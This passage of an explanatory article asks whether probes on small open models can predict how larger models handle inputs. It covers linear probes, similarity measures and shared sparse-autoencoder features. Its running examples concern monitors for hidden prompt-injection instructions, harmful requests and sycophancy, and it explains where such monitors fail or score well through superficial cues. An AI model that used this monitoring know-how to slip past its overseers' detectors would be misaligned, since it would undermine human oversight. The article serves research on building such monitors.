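# Whether a small proxy model's internal signals predict how a much larger model handles inputs

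## What does it mean for a small model to stand in for a large one?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers before it produces a reply. Those numbers carry information about the text and often about the reply. Researchers train small classifiers on them to detect harmful requests, instructions an attacker has hidden in a document, or questions the model will probably get wrong. Google DeepMind already runs such classifiers in its Gemini models, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

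A detector of this kind is normally built for one model. This requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and outsiders can't see the internals of a closed model. One workaround is to use the internals of a small open model instead. The larger model, whose handling of inputs we want to predict, is the *target*, and the smaller one is the *proxy* (some papers call it a surrogate).

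The proxy can stand in for the target in two ways. In *proxy reading*, the proxy processes the input, and a detector on the proxy's internals predicts something about that input or about the target. In *probe transfer*, the target processes the input, and only the detector comes from the proxy.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token's vector separately. Both steps compute an update and add it to the vector. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write the result after layer *l* as a running sum:

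h(*l*) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(*l*) + m(*l*)

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector, and a and m are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. The vectors a model computes at each layer and token are its *activations*.

The length of these vectors varies between models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) compares open models including Qwen2.5-3B, which has 2,048 numbers per vector, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096. The "3B" and "8B" refer to billions of parameters.

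A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations. Most probes are linear, which means that they compute a score

w·h + b

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. Whoever builds the probe also chooses where to read. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, take the vector at the last token of the prompt, about 60% of the way up the stack, before the reply begins. Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe instead averages the score over all the tokens of the prompt.

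Suppose activations had only two numbers and training had produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. An email with a hidden instruction has the activation (3, 1), so its score is 2×3 − 1×1 − 1 = 4. An ordinary email at (1, 2) scores 2×1 − 1×2 − 1 = −1. A logistic function converts these scores to values between 0 and 1, about 0.98 and 0.27, so a threshold of 0.5 flags only the first email. The probe's decision boundary is a straight line across the plane, with suspicious inputs on one side.

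One way to find w is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. A *mean-shift* probe uses a cruder method. It sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones.

The two-number example also shows why you can't copy a probe directly from one model to another. If a second model encodes the same information with its two coordinates swapped, the email with the hidden instruction sits at (1, 3) and scores −2, while the ordinary one sits at (2, 1) and scores 2. The probe flags the wrong email, although the second model separates the two just as well as the first. Real models also differ in width and depth, so a transferred probe needs some form of translation, usually fitted on *anchors*, a fixed set of unlabelled texts that both models process.

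### Proxy reading and probe transfer side by side

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of proxy reading. A source model processes a question q, and a probe f uses the source model's activations to compute a prediction, f(h(q; source)), of whether the target model answered q correctly. If source and target are the same model, f is a *self-probe*, the usual standard of comparison.

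| | Proxy reading | Probe transfer | Self-probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that processes the monitored input | Proxy | Target | Target |
| Activations that the probe reads | Proxy's | Target's | Target's |
| Training labels | From the text, or from the target's answers and actions | From the text, or from the proxy's answers and actions | From the text, or from the target's answers and actions |
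| Access to the target during set-up | None for labels fixed by the text; otherwise its outputs | Its activations on the anchors, without labels | Its activations on labelled examples |
| Access to the target for each new input | None | Its activations | Its activations |

When the goal is to predict a model's behavior, proxy reading and transfer take their labels from different models (see the row on labels). Proxy reading trains a probe on the proxy's activations, using the target's behavior as labels. Transfer uses the proxy's own behavior as labels, in the hope that the same pattern in the target's activations goes with the same behavior.

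The most common reason for wanting a proxy is lack of access to the target model's internals, and only proxy reading works without that access. According to Chlenski and colleagues, the interfaces to most widely used models offer at best the log-probabilities of a few likely next tokens, and the Claude and GPT-5 families offer none. With proxy reading, an outside auditor can send questions to such a model, grade its answers and train a probe on an open model to predict the grades. Probe transfer needs the target's activations for every input, so it suits a company that runs the target itself and wants to reuse a detector built elsewhere.

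Another reason to use a stand-in is to avoid labelling prompts again. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) notes that each time a model changes, a new self-probe requires someone to collect labelled prompts, extract the new model's activations and fit the probe again. Alpman and Altun advise retraining on the target whenever the original labelled texts are still available, since this takes little effort and usually works better. They see a use for transfer where the texts have been deleted, cannot leave a protected environment or belong to an outside vendor. In their tests, on models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, a probe transferred from a single model did about as well as a self-probe trained on between 4 and 57 labelled examples, depending on the task. For anyone who can label a hundred or so prompts, training a self-probe is probably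 the better first option.

The methods also differ in running cost. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double the bill, whereas a probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. Their best probes performed about as well as prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A transferred probe keeps all of this advantage. Proxy reading keeps only part of it because the proxy must also process every input, but a proxy with a twentieth of the target's parameters adds only about a twentieth to the cost of processing the prompt.

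### Three kinds of label

What a probe's success means depends on what it was trained to predict.

An *input label* depends only on the text, so it stays the same whichever model processes that text. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, planted malicious instructions in the web pages that a computer-using agent works through, and labelled each step by whether an injection was present. They state that the label does not mean the attack succeeded.

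A *correctness label* records whether the target's answer to a question is right, so two models can have opposite labels on the same question. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations after it had processed a question but before it generated anything, and trained probes on them to predict whether its answer would be correct.

A *behaviour label* records what the target does. In Alpman and Altun's example, the label is 1 if the target abandons its own answer to agree with an opinion the user has stated, which is known as sycophancy.

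Some tasks that seem to be about a model's correctness use labels that depend only on the input. For example, Bakker and Louizos train probes to pick out the correct option in multiple-choice questions. That option is the same for every model, so a probe could be very good at picking it out without helping to predict which questions a particular target model will get wrong.

A good result with input labels therefore does not carry over to the other kinds. An input label, such as whether a prompt contains a hidden instruction, is the same whichever model reads the prompt. Any model that represents the property can be used to predict it, and a competent small model may represent it as well as a large one. Correctness and behaviour labels, however, vary from model to model. Alpman and Altun compared which prompts made different models give in to a user whose opinion contradicted the model's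 own answer. Agreement between models was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a probe that captured one model's sycophancy without error would still often be wrong about another's.

Even within a single model, a probe that detects harmful requests does not necessarily detect refusals. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent the harmfulness of a request and their refusal of it along separate directions, and that a model may refuse a request that its activations represent as harmless.

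Some behaviour labels are easy to predict, though. Bakker and Louizos also trained probes to predict which option a model was about to choose, and these were almost perfect after transfer. The probe reads the target's activations just before it answers, when its choice is mostly settled. In proxy reading, the activations at that point reflect the proxy's own choice, so they can predict the target's choice only to the extent that the two models tend to choose alike.

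Correctness labels raise the same problem. Ashuach and colleagues divide the information in an activation into a public part, which any model can work out from the text, such as the question's topic, and a private part, such as whether this particular model recalled the fact. A proxy has the public part and its own private part, but not the target's private part.

### Measures of accuracy

The usual measure of a detector's performance is its *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

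A deployed monitor needs a strict threshold because nearly all traffic is harmless. A 5% false-alarm rate on a million harmless prompts means 50,000 false flags. *Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate* accounts for this by measuring the share of harmful inputs a detector catches when its threshold is set so that only, say, 5% of harmless inputs trigger it.

The harmless inputs used to set a detector's threshold have to resemble the inputs it will receive. Alpman and Altun set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on harmless prompts from one dataset, then applied it to XSTest, which includes safe prompts worded to look dangerous. The false-alarm rate on XSTest's safe prompts rose to 31% for a transferred probe and 27% for a self-probe.

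To judge what a change of model costs, researchers compare the transferred probe with a self-probe. *Retention* is the share of the self-probe's advantage over guessing that survives:

retention = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (self-probe AUROC − 0.5)

If the transferred probe has an AUROC of 0.86 and the self-probe 0.90, retention is 0.36/0.40, or 90%. Subtracting 0.5 from both scores gives a transferred probe that does no better than chance a retention of 0%. Without the subtraction, that probe would get 56%, and the one in this example would get 96%.

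Retention is a ratio, so it can look good even when the self-probe it is measured against is poor. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Alpman and Altun report retention of about 95% for mean-shift probes, but the self-probe reached only 0.79.

The more serious problem is that AUROC is in effect the average recall across all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, while operators care about the low end. For example, the self-probe with an AUROC of 0.90 might average 70% recall at false-alarm rates below 10%. If the transferred probe averages only 30% there and matches the self-probe everywhere else, its AUROC falls by only 0.04, to 0.86, because the 40-point loss covers a tenth of the range. Retention is still 90%, but the transferred probe catches less than half as much as the self-probe at the only false-alarm rates operators would use.

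Measured losses are smaller than in this invented case, but they are in the same direction. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict a behaviour label, whether a separate safety classifier would judge a model's reply unsafe. On prompts from the Toxic-chat dataset, transfer kept 89.6% of the self-probe's advantage over guessing, while recall at a 10% false-alarm rate fell from 65.9% to 53.0%. On BeaverTails, another set of safety prompts, transfer kept 81.1% of the advantage and recall fell from 82.0% to 63.5%. The 63.5% figure is uncertain by about ten points either way because few of the replies were unsafe.

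Two probes with similar AUROCs can also catch very different shares of unsafe prompts at the same false-alarm rate. Alpman and Altun transferred probes to new models and tested them on XSTest. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a logistic-regression probe with an AUROC of about 0.9 caught 50.7% of the unsafe prompts, while a mean-shift probe with an AUROC of 0.97 caught 81.1%, close to the 86.0% of a mean-shift self-probe.

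None of these measures shows what a probe is detecting. For injections placed in the text of a page or in a tool's output, Li and colleagues compared their probe with a classifier that had no access to the model and used only four numbers, such as the prompt's length and how much longer it was than the clean version. The classifier separated attacked from clean steps perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, while the probe scored 0.705 and 0.771. A real monitor would have no clean version to compare with, but in a test built like this one, a proxy could score well just by detecting that the prompt had become longer.

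## Do small and large models arrange inputs in the same way?

A small model can stand in for a large one only if the two encode inputs in related ways. Researchers usually test this by giving both models the same inputs and checking whether inputs that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other.

### Comparing models of different widths

To compare models whose activation vectors differ in length, such as 2,048 and 4,096 numbers, you can measure within each model how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs. With n inputs, this gives an n-by-n table for each model, whatever its width, and the two tables are easy to compare because they are the same size.

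The most common measure of this kind is linear *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for neural networks. Put one model's activations in a matrix X, with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate, and the other model's in Y. Subtract each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

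where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number comes out of the two n-by-n tables of dot products. Multiply matching entries, add up the results, and divide by the sizes of the two tables. A score of 1 means that the tables are proportional. Rotating a model's activations, or multiplying them all by one number, changes nothing, so two models that differ only by a swap of coordinates score 1.

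Take four emails, a target with two numbers per activation and a proxy with one.

| Email | Target | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Football, with a hidden instruction | (3, 1) | 3 |
| Football, ordinary | (3, −1) | 3 |
| Cooking, with a hidden instruction | (−3, 1) | −3 |
| Cooking, ordinary | (−3, −1) | −3 |

The dot products of the first email with all four (itself included) are 10, 8, −8 and −10 in the target, and 9, 9, −9 and −9 in the proxy. Multiplying matching entries and adding gives 90 + 72 + 72 + 90 = 324. The two rows have lengths √328 ≈ 18.11 and √324 = 18, so the score is 324/(18.11 × 18) ≈ 0.994. The other rows contain the same numbers in a different order, so 0.994 is also the CKA of the whole table.

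*SVCCA* (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) compares directions. It first keeps only the directions that explain most of each model's variance, say 99%. It then finds one direction in each model such that the inputs' positions along the two correlate as strongly as possible, then another pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average correlation. Every direction kept in the first step counts equally, even if the inputs vary little along it. In the email example, the proxy has a single direction, which correlates perfectly with the target's topic direction, so the score is 1.

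*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* ignores distances and asks only which inputs are close. For each input i, list its k nearest neighbours in model X and in model Y, and count how many appear on both lists:

overlap = average over i of |N(i, X) ∩ N(i, Y)| / k

If three of an input's ten neighbours appear on both lists, that input scores 0.3. In the email example, with k = 1, both models place each email nearest to the other email on the same topic, so the overlap is 1.

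These measures can disagree badly. Canonical correlation ignores any stretching of the activations, and Kornblith and colleagues proved that this makes it useless when a model has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. A linear map can then move the inputs into any arrangement at all, so unrelated models look identical. With 4,096 coordinates, a thousand prompts are far too few, unless SVCCA's first step removes most of the directions. Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights and checked whether each layer's closest match in another copy was the corresponding layer. With CKA it was 99.3% of the time, and with SVCCA at most 15.1%. (On Transformers, the architecture behind language models, all the measures did reasonably well.)

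### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Kornblith and colleagues also noticed that wide image classifiers resembled one another more than narrow ones did. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) generalized from such observations in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argued that as networks grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks have different training data or objectives, or one learns from images and another from text.

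They gave three reasons to expect convergence:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ.
- If there is a best representation, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it.
- Deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with size. Large models would then settle on the same simple solution, although they could express many complicated ones.

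They also proved a version of the claim for an idealised world in which every observation corresponds to exactly one underlying event. In that world, all models in a family that learns which observations occur together produce the same table of similarities, whether they learn from pictures or words. Each entry measures how much more often two observations occur together than chance would predict.

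Huh and colleagues drew their evidence from two comparisons of nearest-neighbour overlap. In the first, among 78 vision models, those that did well on a suite of image tasks were more alike than those that did badly. In the second, they gave language models captions from Wikipedia and vision models the matching pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the pictures. But this overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether that indicates strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement.

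The hypothesis is less encouraging for proxies than it may sound, because the resemblance it predicts is among large, capable models. Huh and colleagues write that "each weak model is weak in its own way". A 1-billion-parameter proxy may be one of these weak models, and making only the target model larger would not change that.

### Does the rise with scale survive correction?

A wide model can score higher on CKA simply because its activations have more coordinates. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that two sets of unrelated random activations have a CKA above zero, and that this chance score grows with the ratio of coordinates to inputs. In the image–text comparison, which used 1,024 pairs, the ratio ran from 0.19 to 8. Depth adds a further bias because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the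 other and report the highest score, which gives a deeper model more chances to score high by luck.

Their correction is to shuffle the inputs of one model, so that captions no longer go with their pictures, and to repeat the whole analysis, including the search over layers. Many shuffles show what chance alone produces. If c is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

(raw score − c) / (1 − c)

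or zero if this is negative. A raw CKA of 0.60 with c = 0.50, for example, becomes 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. CKA's correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The chance level of this overlap is k/(n − 1), about 1% here, and doesn't depend on width. The researchers concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other, and that evidence for convergence of the overall geometry is weak.

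The number of inputs also matters, because the ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1% and may have little in common beyond a broad subject. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the pool to 15 million image–text pairs, so that the ten nearest neighbours were close matches. Overlap between a language model and a vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With a pool of one million, stronger language models no longer showed more overlap than weaker ones, though their advantage returned when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the pool. They also extended the original comparison to 55 language models and found that recent ones, measured by reasoning and knowledge tests, no longer followed the trend of greater overlap in stronger models.

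So the rise with scale holds for coarse neighbourhoods and mostly fails for CKA and for fine neighbourhoods, at least between text and images.

Gröger and colleagues regard their result as a refinement of the hypothesis, since models that converged completely would also share neighbours. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) go further and dispute that the convergence is only local. They point out that CKA, unlike neighbour overlap, both covers the whole arrangement and depends on exact distances. To separate these two properties, they drew the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs in each model and counted the links the two networks shared. This measure covers the whole arrangement but does not depend on exact distances, and it still rose with capability after correction.

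Convergence weakened when You and colleagues also required distances to agree. At a setting where a 10% mismatch in distance reduced a shared link's weight to about 0.39, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. Under stricter settings, the scores also rose less steeply with model capability.

Huh and colleagues had anticipated part of Koepke and colleagues' objection. A caption leaves out much of what a picture shows, so the two models cannot agree completely, and in Huh and colleagues' test longer captions raised agreement. Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the level that two vision models reach with each other.

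Other critics object to the hypothesis itself. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that calling two representations the same means little until someone specifies which transformations count as leaving them the same. If enough transformations are allowed, any two models agree, as the comparison of measures above shows. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the reported agreement is spurious correlation. All 204 pairs passed the shuffling test for neighbour overlap, which rules out pure chance, but their agreement could still come from superficial properties of the inputs, such as length. If both models encode length, the resulting agreement disappears when the inputs are shuffled, so the test counts it as real similarity.

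### Two language models with the same text

The tests of the trend all paired language models with vision models. Agreement is much higher between models that process the same text, as a proxy and its target usually do. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the pool to millions, pairs of the same kind, such as the 3-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. These overlaps are far above 0.008, but many of each input's closest neighbours still differ between the two models.

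Agreement is also weaker among similar texts. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models by ranking all pairs of texts by distance in each model and correlating the rankings. The correlation was about 0.53 across all pairs, but near 0.10 for pairs within the closest 0.5% of neighbours. Part of the drop may occur because close pairs differ little in distance, so small errors affect their ranking more. Still, a detector often has to separate near neighbours, such as an email with a hidden instruction and the same email without it.

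Wu and Khosla then gave one model the original sentences and the other model altered ones. Swapping who did what to whom ("The president advised the doctor") hardly changed the correlation, while changes to negation cut it from 0.43 to 0.18. Even lists of made-up words produced a correlation of 0.31 when both models received them. Much of the shared arrangement therefore seems to reflect which words are present. Both models could still encode who did what to whom, but along a direction with too little variation to affect the overall distances.

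Choosing a proxy from the target's own family probably helps. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that, among 23 open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, pairs from the same family tended to have higher CKA. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), the arrangements of emotions in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.919, while three pairs of small models from different families averaged 0.825. The Llama comparison is a single pair with less than a threefold difference in size, so it is weak evidence about a 3-billion-parameter proxy for a target a hundred times larger.

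### Why similar geometry need not mean similar function

The proxy in the email example has a CKA of 0.994 with the target but cannot be used to detect hidden instructions. Its activation is 3 for both football emails and −3 for both cooking emails, so no probe can distinguish the attacked email in each pair from the ordinary one. The second number in the target's activation separates them perfectly.

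Another proxy could encode both properties with the emphasis reversed, placing the four emails at (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). A probe on its second number would be perfectly accurate.

| Proxy | CKA with target | Canonical correlation | Neighbour overlap (k = 1) | Best probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 0.994 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both properties, emphasis reversed | 0.22 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

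CKA and neighbour overlap both favour the useless proxy, and canonical correlation can't tell the two apart.

The reason for CKA's mistake is visible in another form of its formula, which Kornblith and colleagues derived:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is proportional to the variance along the target's i-th main direction, and uᵢ lists the inputs' positions along it, scaled to length 1. μⱼ and vⱼ are the same quantities for the proxy. The formula weights each match between directions by the product of their variances. If the proxy is identical to the target except for one missing direction with variance λ, the formula reduces to √(1 − λ²/Σλᵢ²). In the email example, the variances are in the ratio 36 to 4, so losing the smaller direction gives a CKA of 0.994. Losing a direction with a hundredth of the largest variance would lower CKA by at most 0.00005, even if a detector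 used only that direction.

Real models show the same effect. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that the largest directions dominate CKA, so it is insensitive to meaningful differences in smaller ones. In Koepke and colleagues' image–text comparison, three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. Agreement between text and images was 83–92% as high as agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as high when measured by the full ranking of distances.

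A low score can also mislead, as the reversed proxy shows. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states more generally that two models can match exactly and still have a low CKA if they scale their features differently. It also notes that a score from a finite sample holds only for the inputs in that sample. A high CKA on Wikipedia text is therefore no evidence about prompts with hidden instructions.

A detector's scores carry over from the proxy to the target only if the models agree along the direction it uses. Chlenski and colleagues give two conditions for this. First, a matrix A must convert the proxy's activations into the target's, so that z(target) ≈ A z(proxy). Second, Aᵀ must map the target's direction v to a multiple of the proxy's, so that Aᵀv(target) ≈ c·v(proxy) for some constant c. The score in the target is then approximately c times the score in the proxy. CKA tests neither condition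 for a particular v.

Similarity scores still have uses. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used one, SVCCA, to choose which layer of a larger model to pair with a given layer of a smaller one. But training a probe on one model and measuring its accuracy on another, as Bakker and Louizos did, tests directly whether the two share a property. Their probes use an input's angular distances to the anchors, and on average the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the self-probe's advantage over guessing. Distances are therefore similar enough across language models for many detectors to transfer, though they largely differ between language and vision models. Transfer was weaker on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The self-probe had an AUROC of 0.89 and transferred probes averaged 0.73, so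 probes trained on other models recovered only part of the information in the target's activations.

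## Do small and large models share individual features?

A similarity score for a whole layer can be high even when one model lacks the direction a detector needs, so some researchers compare models feature by feature. A *feature* is a direction in activation space that represents a recognisable property of the input, such as legal citations or negative emotion.

### Splitting activations into features

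The obvious units to compare are neurons, the individual coordinates inside a model's feed-forward step. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) correlated every pair of neurons across GPT-2 models trained from five different random seeds, using 100 million tokens. They found that only 1–5% of neurons were *universal*, meaning they consistently fired on the same inputs in different models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 Small models, counts a neuron as universal if its best correlation with a neuron in another model is more than 0.5 higher than its best correlation after a random rotation of that model's neurons.

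One likely reason for the low share is that many neurons respond to several unrelated properties. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for cleaner units. It is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

f = σ(E h + b)

ĥ = D f + c

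Here f has one entry per feature and is usually much longer than h. The function σ sets negative entries to zero, and in the common *TopK* version it also sets all but the k largest to zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction, so ĥ is the sum of these directions weighted by f, plus a constant c. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. Versions without TopK also penalize the sum of f's entries, which keeps most entries at zero.

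In the earlier email example, the target's activations were (3, 1) for the football email with a hidden instruction and (−3, −1) for the ordinary cooking email. A dictionary with the four directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) would describe these emails well. The football email gets f = (3, 0, 1, 0), which means "football, strength 3" and "hidden instruction, strength 1". The cooking email gets f = (0, 3, 0, 1).

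To match features between two models, researchers run the same text through both and correlate when the features fire. For feature i in one model and feature j in the other, the score is

ρ(i, j) = average of (fᵢ − mean fᵢ)(gⱼ − mean gⱼ) / (sᵢ sⱼ)

where the average runs over tokens, f and g are the two models' feature strengths, and sᵢ and sⱼ are their standard deviations. The partner of feature i is the j with the highest score. In the email example, the target's football feature has strengths 3, 3, 0, 0 on the four emails, and so does the football feature of the topic-only proxy, so they correlate perfectly. The target's hidden-instruction feature has strengths 1, 0, 1, 0, and its correlation with both of the proxy's features is 0. Matching features therefore exposes the gap that a CKA of 0.994 concealed.

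### Which features have partners?

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, applied this method to Pythia-160M, a Transformer, and Mamba-130M, which has no attention step and carries information forward in a running state. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 features for every layer of both models, then ran both models on a million tokens of web text. Pythia's features had an average correlation of 0.74 with their closest matches in Mamba, and more than 30% had a correlation above 0.95. The same comparison between neurons found almost no similarity.

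The best matches were mostly simple features that fire on particular tokens, such as punctuation marks, digits or word endings. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The two versions often shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples of it. A property such as "this document contains an instruction meant for the AI" is probably more like the complex features.

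These two models are about the same size. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, included pairs of different sizes, among them Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 16,384 features in each dictionary. Using 22,500 tokens of text, they paired each feature with the most highly correlated feature in the other model. They then discarded pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of pairs remained, with a range of 10–30% across comparisons.

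Lan and colleagues also tested whether the remaining features were arranged similarly in the two models by applying SVCCA to the features' directions instead of to activations. The score between layer 11 of the 2B model and layer 21 of the 9B model was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A linear map can therefore align much of the two sets of directions, which is encouraging for probe transfer, but the score covers only pairs that had already passed a filter for agreement. The distances between features agreed much less, with a correlation of 0.195.

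Chen and colleagues moved whole dictionaries from smaller models to larger ones in the same family. They fitted one linear map from the large model's activations to the small model's and another in the opposite direction (the next section explains how). The moved dictionary maps a large-model activation into the small model's activation space, splits it into the small model's features, and maps the reconstruction back to the large model's space. The table gives the share of variance that each dictionary fails to reconstruct and how much the model's next-token loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

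| Small model → larger model | Unexplained variance, small model | Unexplained variance, larger model | Added loss, small model | Added loss, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M → Pythia-160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 Small → GPT-2 Medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B → Gemma-2-9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The Gemma dictionary left 21% of the variance unexplained in the model it was trained on, and twice as much in the 9B model. Some of the loss in the 9B model is unavoidable, because a dictionary moved from Gemma-2-2B can span at most 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions in the larger model's activations.

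The moved features were still a useful starting point for training. Chen and colleagues continued training the moved dictionary on Pythia-160M, and the dictionary reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than one trained from scratch.

Chen and colleagues also examined which kinds of feature transferred from the small model to the large one. They had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping its structure but changing its content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature *structural* if it fired on all the versions, as a feature for the last comma in a list would, and *semantic* if it fired on only some, as a feature for food would. They then measured how well each feature's contribution to next-token prediction correlated between the two models.

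Between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. If so, a small model could share a general feature for medical advice with a larger one but lack a feature for a particular class of drug. The experiment cannot confirm this because every feature in the transferred dictionary came from the small model.

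### One dictionary for several models

Matching two finished dictionaries may miss properties that both models encode if the dictionaries divide them up differently. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single dictionary of 32,768 features on four models from different families: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each dictionary entry is the same feature for all four.

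Since the four models split text into different tokens, training used activations from points where all four had processed the same stretch of text. At each step, the procedure selected 128 features for all the models to use. Half the time it combined the four encoders' scores, and half the time it used the scores of one randomly chosen model so that the dictionary would also work with one model alone. The training objective also required each model's feature strengths to reconstruct the other models' activations.

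The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as four separate ones. When each encoder selected its own 128 features for a token, all four models had an average of 59 in common. Reconstructions from those common features alone explained 72.5% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for all 128. The correlation between a feature's strengths in different models was also 1.8 times as high as when dictionaries were trained separately and matched afterwards.

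Part of this agreement arises because the training objective rewards it. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing the requirement to reconstruct other models' activations reduced the typical correlation from 0.874 to 0.698. Ognev and colleagues also froze the dictionary and attached models not used to build it, training only a new encoder and decoder for each. The frozen dictionary explained 101% as much variance for Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another company, as that model's own separate dictionary did. This agreement is not independent, because training fits the new encoder to the features that the original models select. But apart from its final cut-off, the encoder is linear, like a probe, so its success means that something close to the same features can be read linearly from the new model's activations.

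The models seem more similar in what a feature detects than in how they use it. Ognev and colleagues scored features on how well they reflect the text the model is reading and on how much they affect what it writes. The average correlations between models were only 0.52 and 0.48 for these scores, compared with about 0.9 for ratings of how clearly a written description fitted a feature. A shared feature is therefore better evidence that a proxy can predict an input label than that it can predict the target's behaviour.

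Ognev and colleagues tested four models, all with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The results show that models from different families can share features when they are similar in size. They did not test whether a 1-billion-parameter model shares features with one a hundred times larger.

### Dictionaries from the same model already differ

The main objection to these comparisons is that a sparse autoencoder does not find one fixed set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Both autoencoders describe the same activation space, so Paulo and Belrose could compare feature directions without correlating firing patterns. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions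 at right angles. They matched features one-to-one to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both gave the same match with a similarity of at least 0.7.

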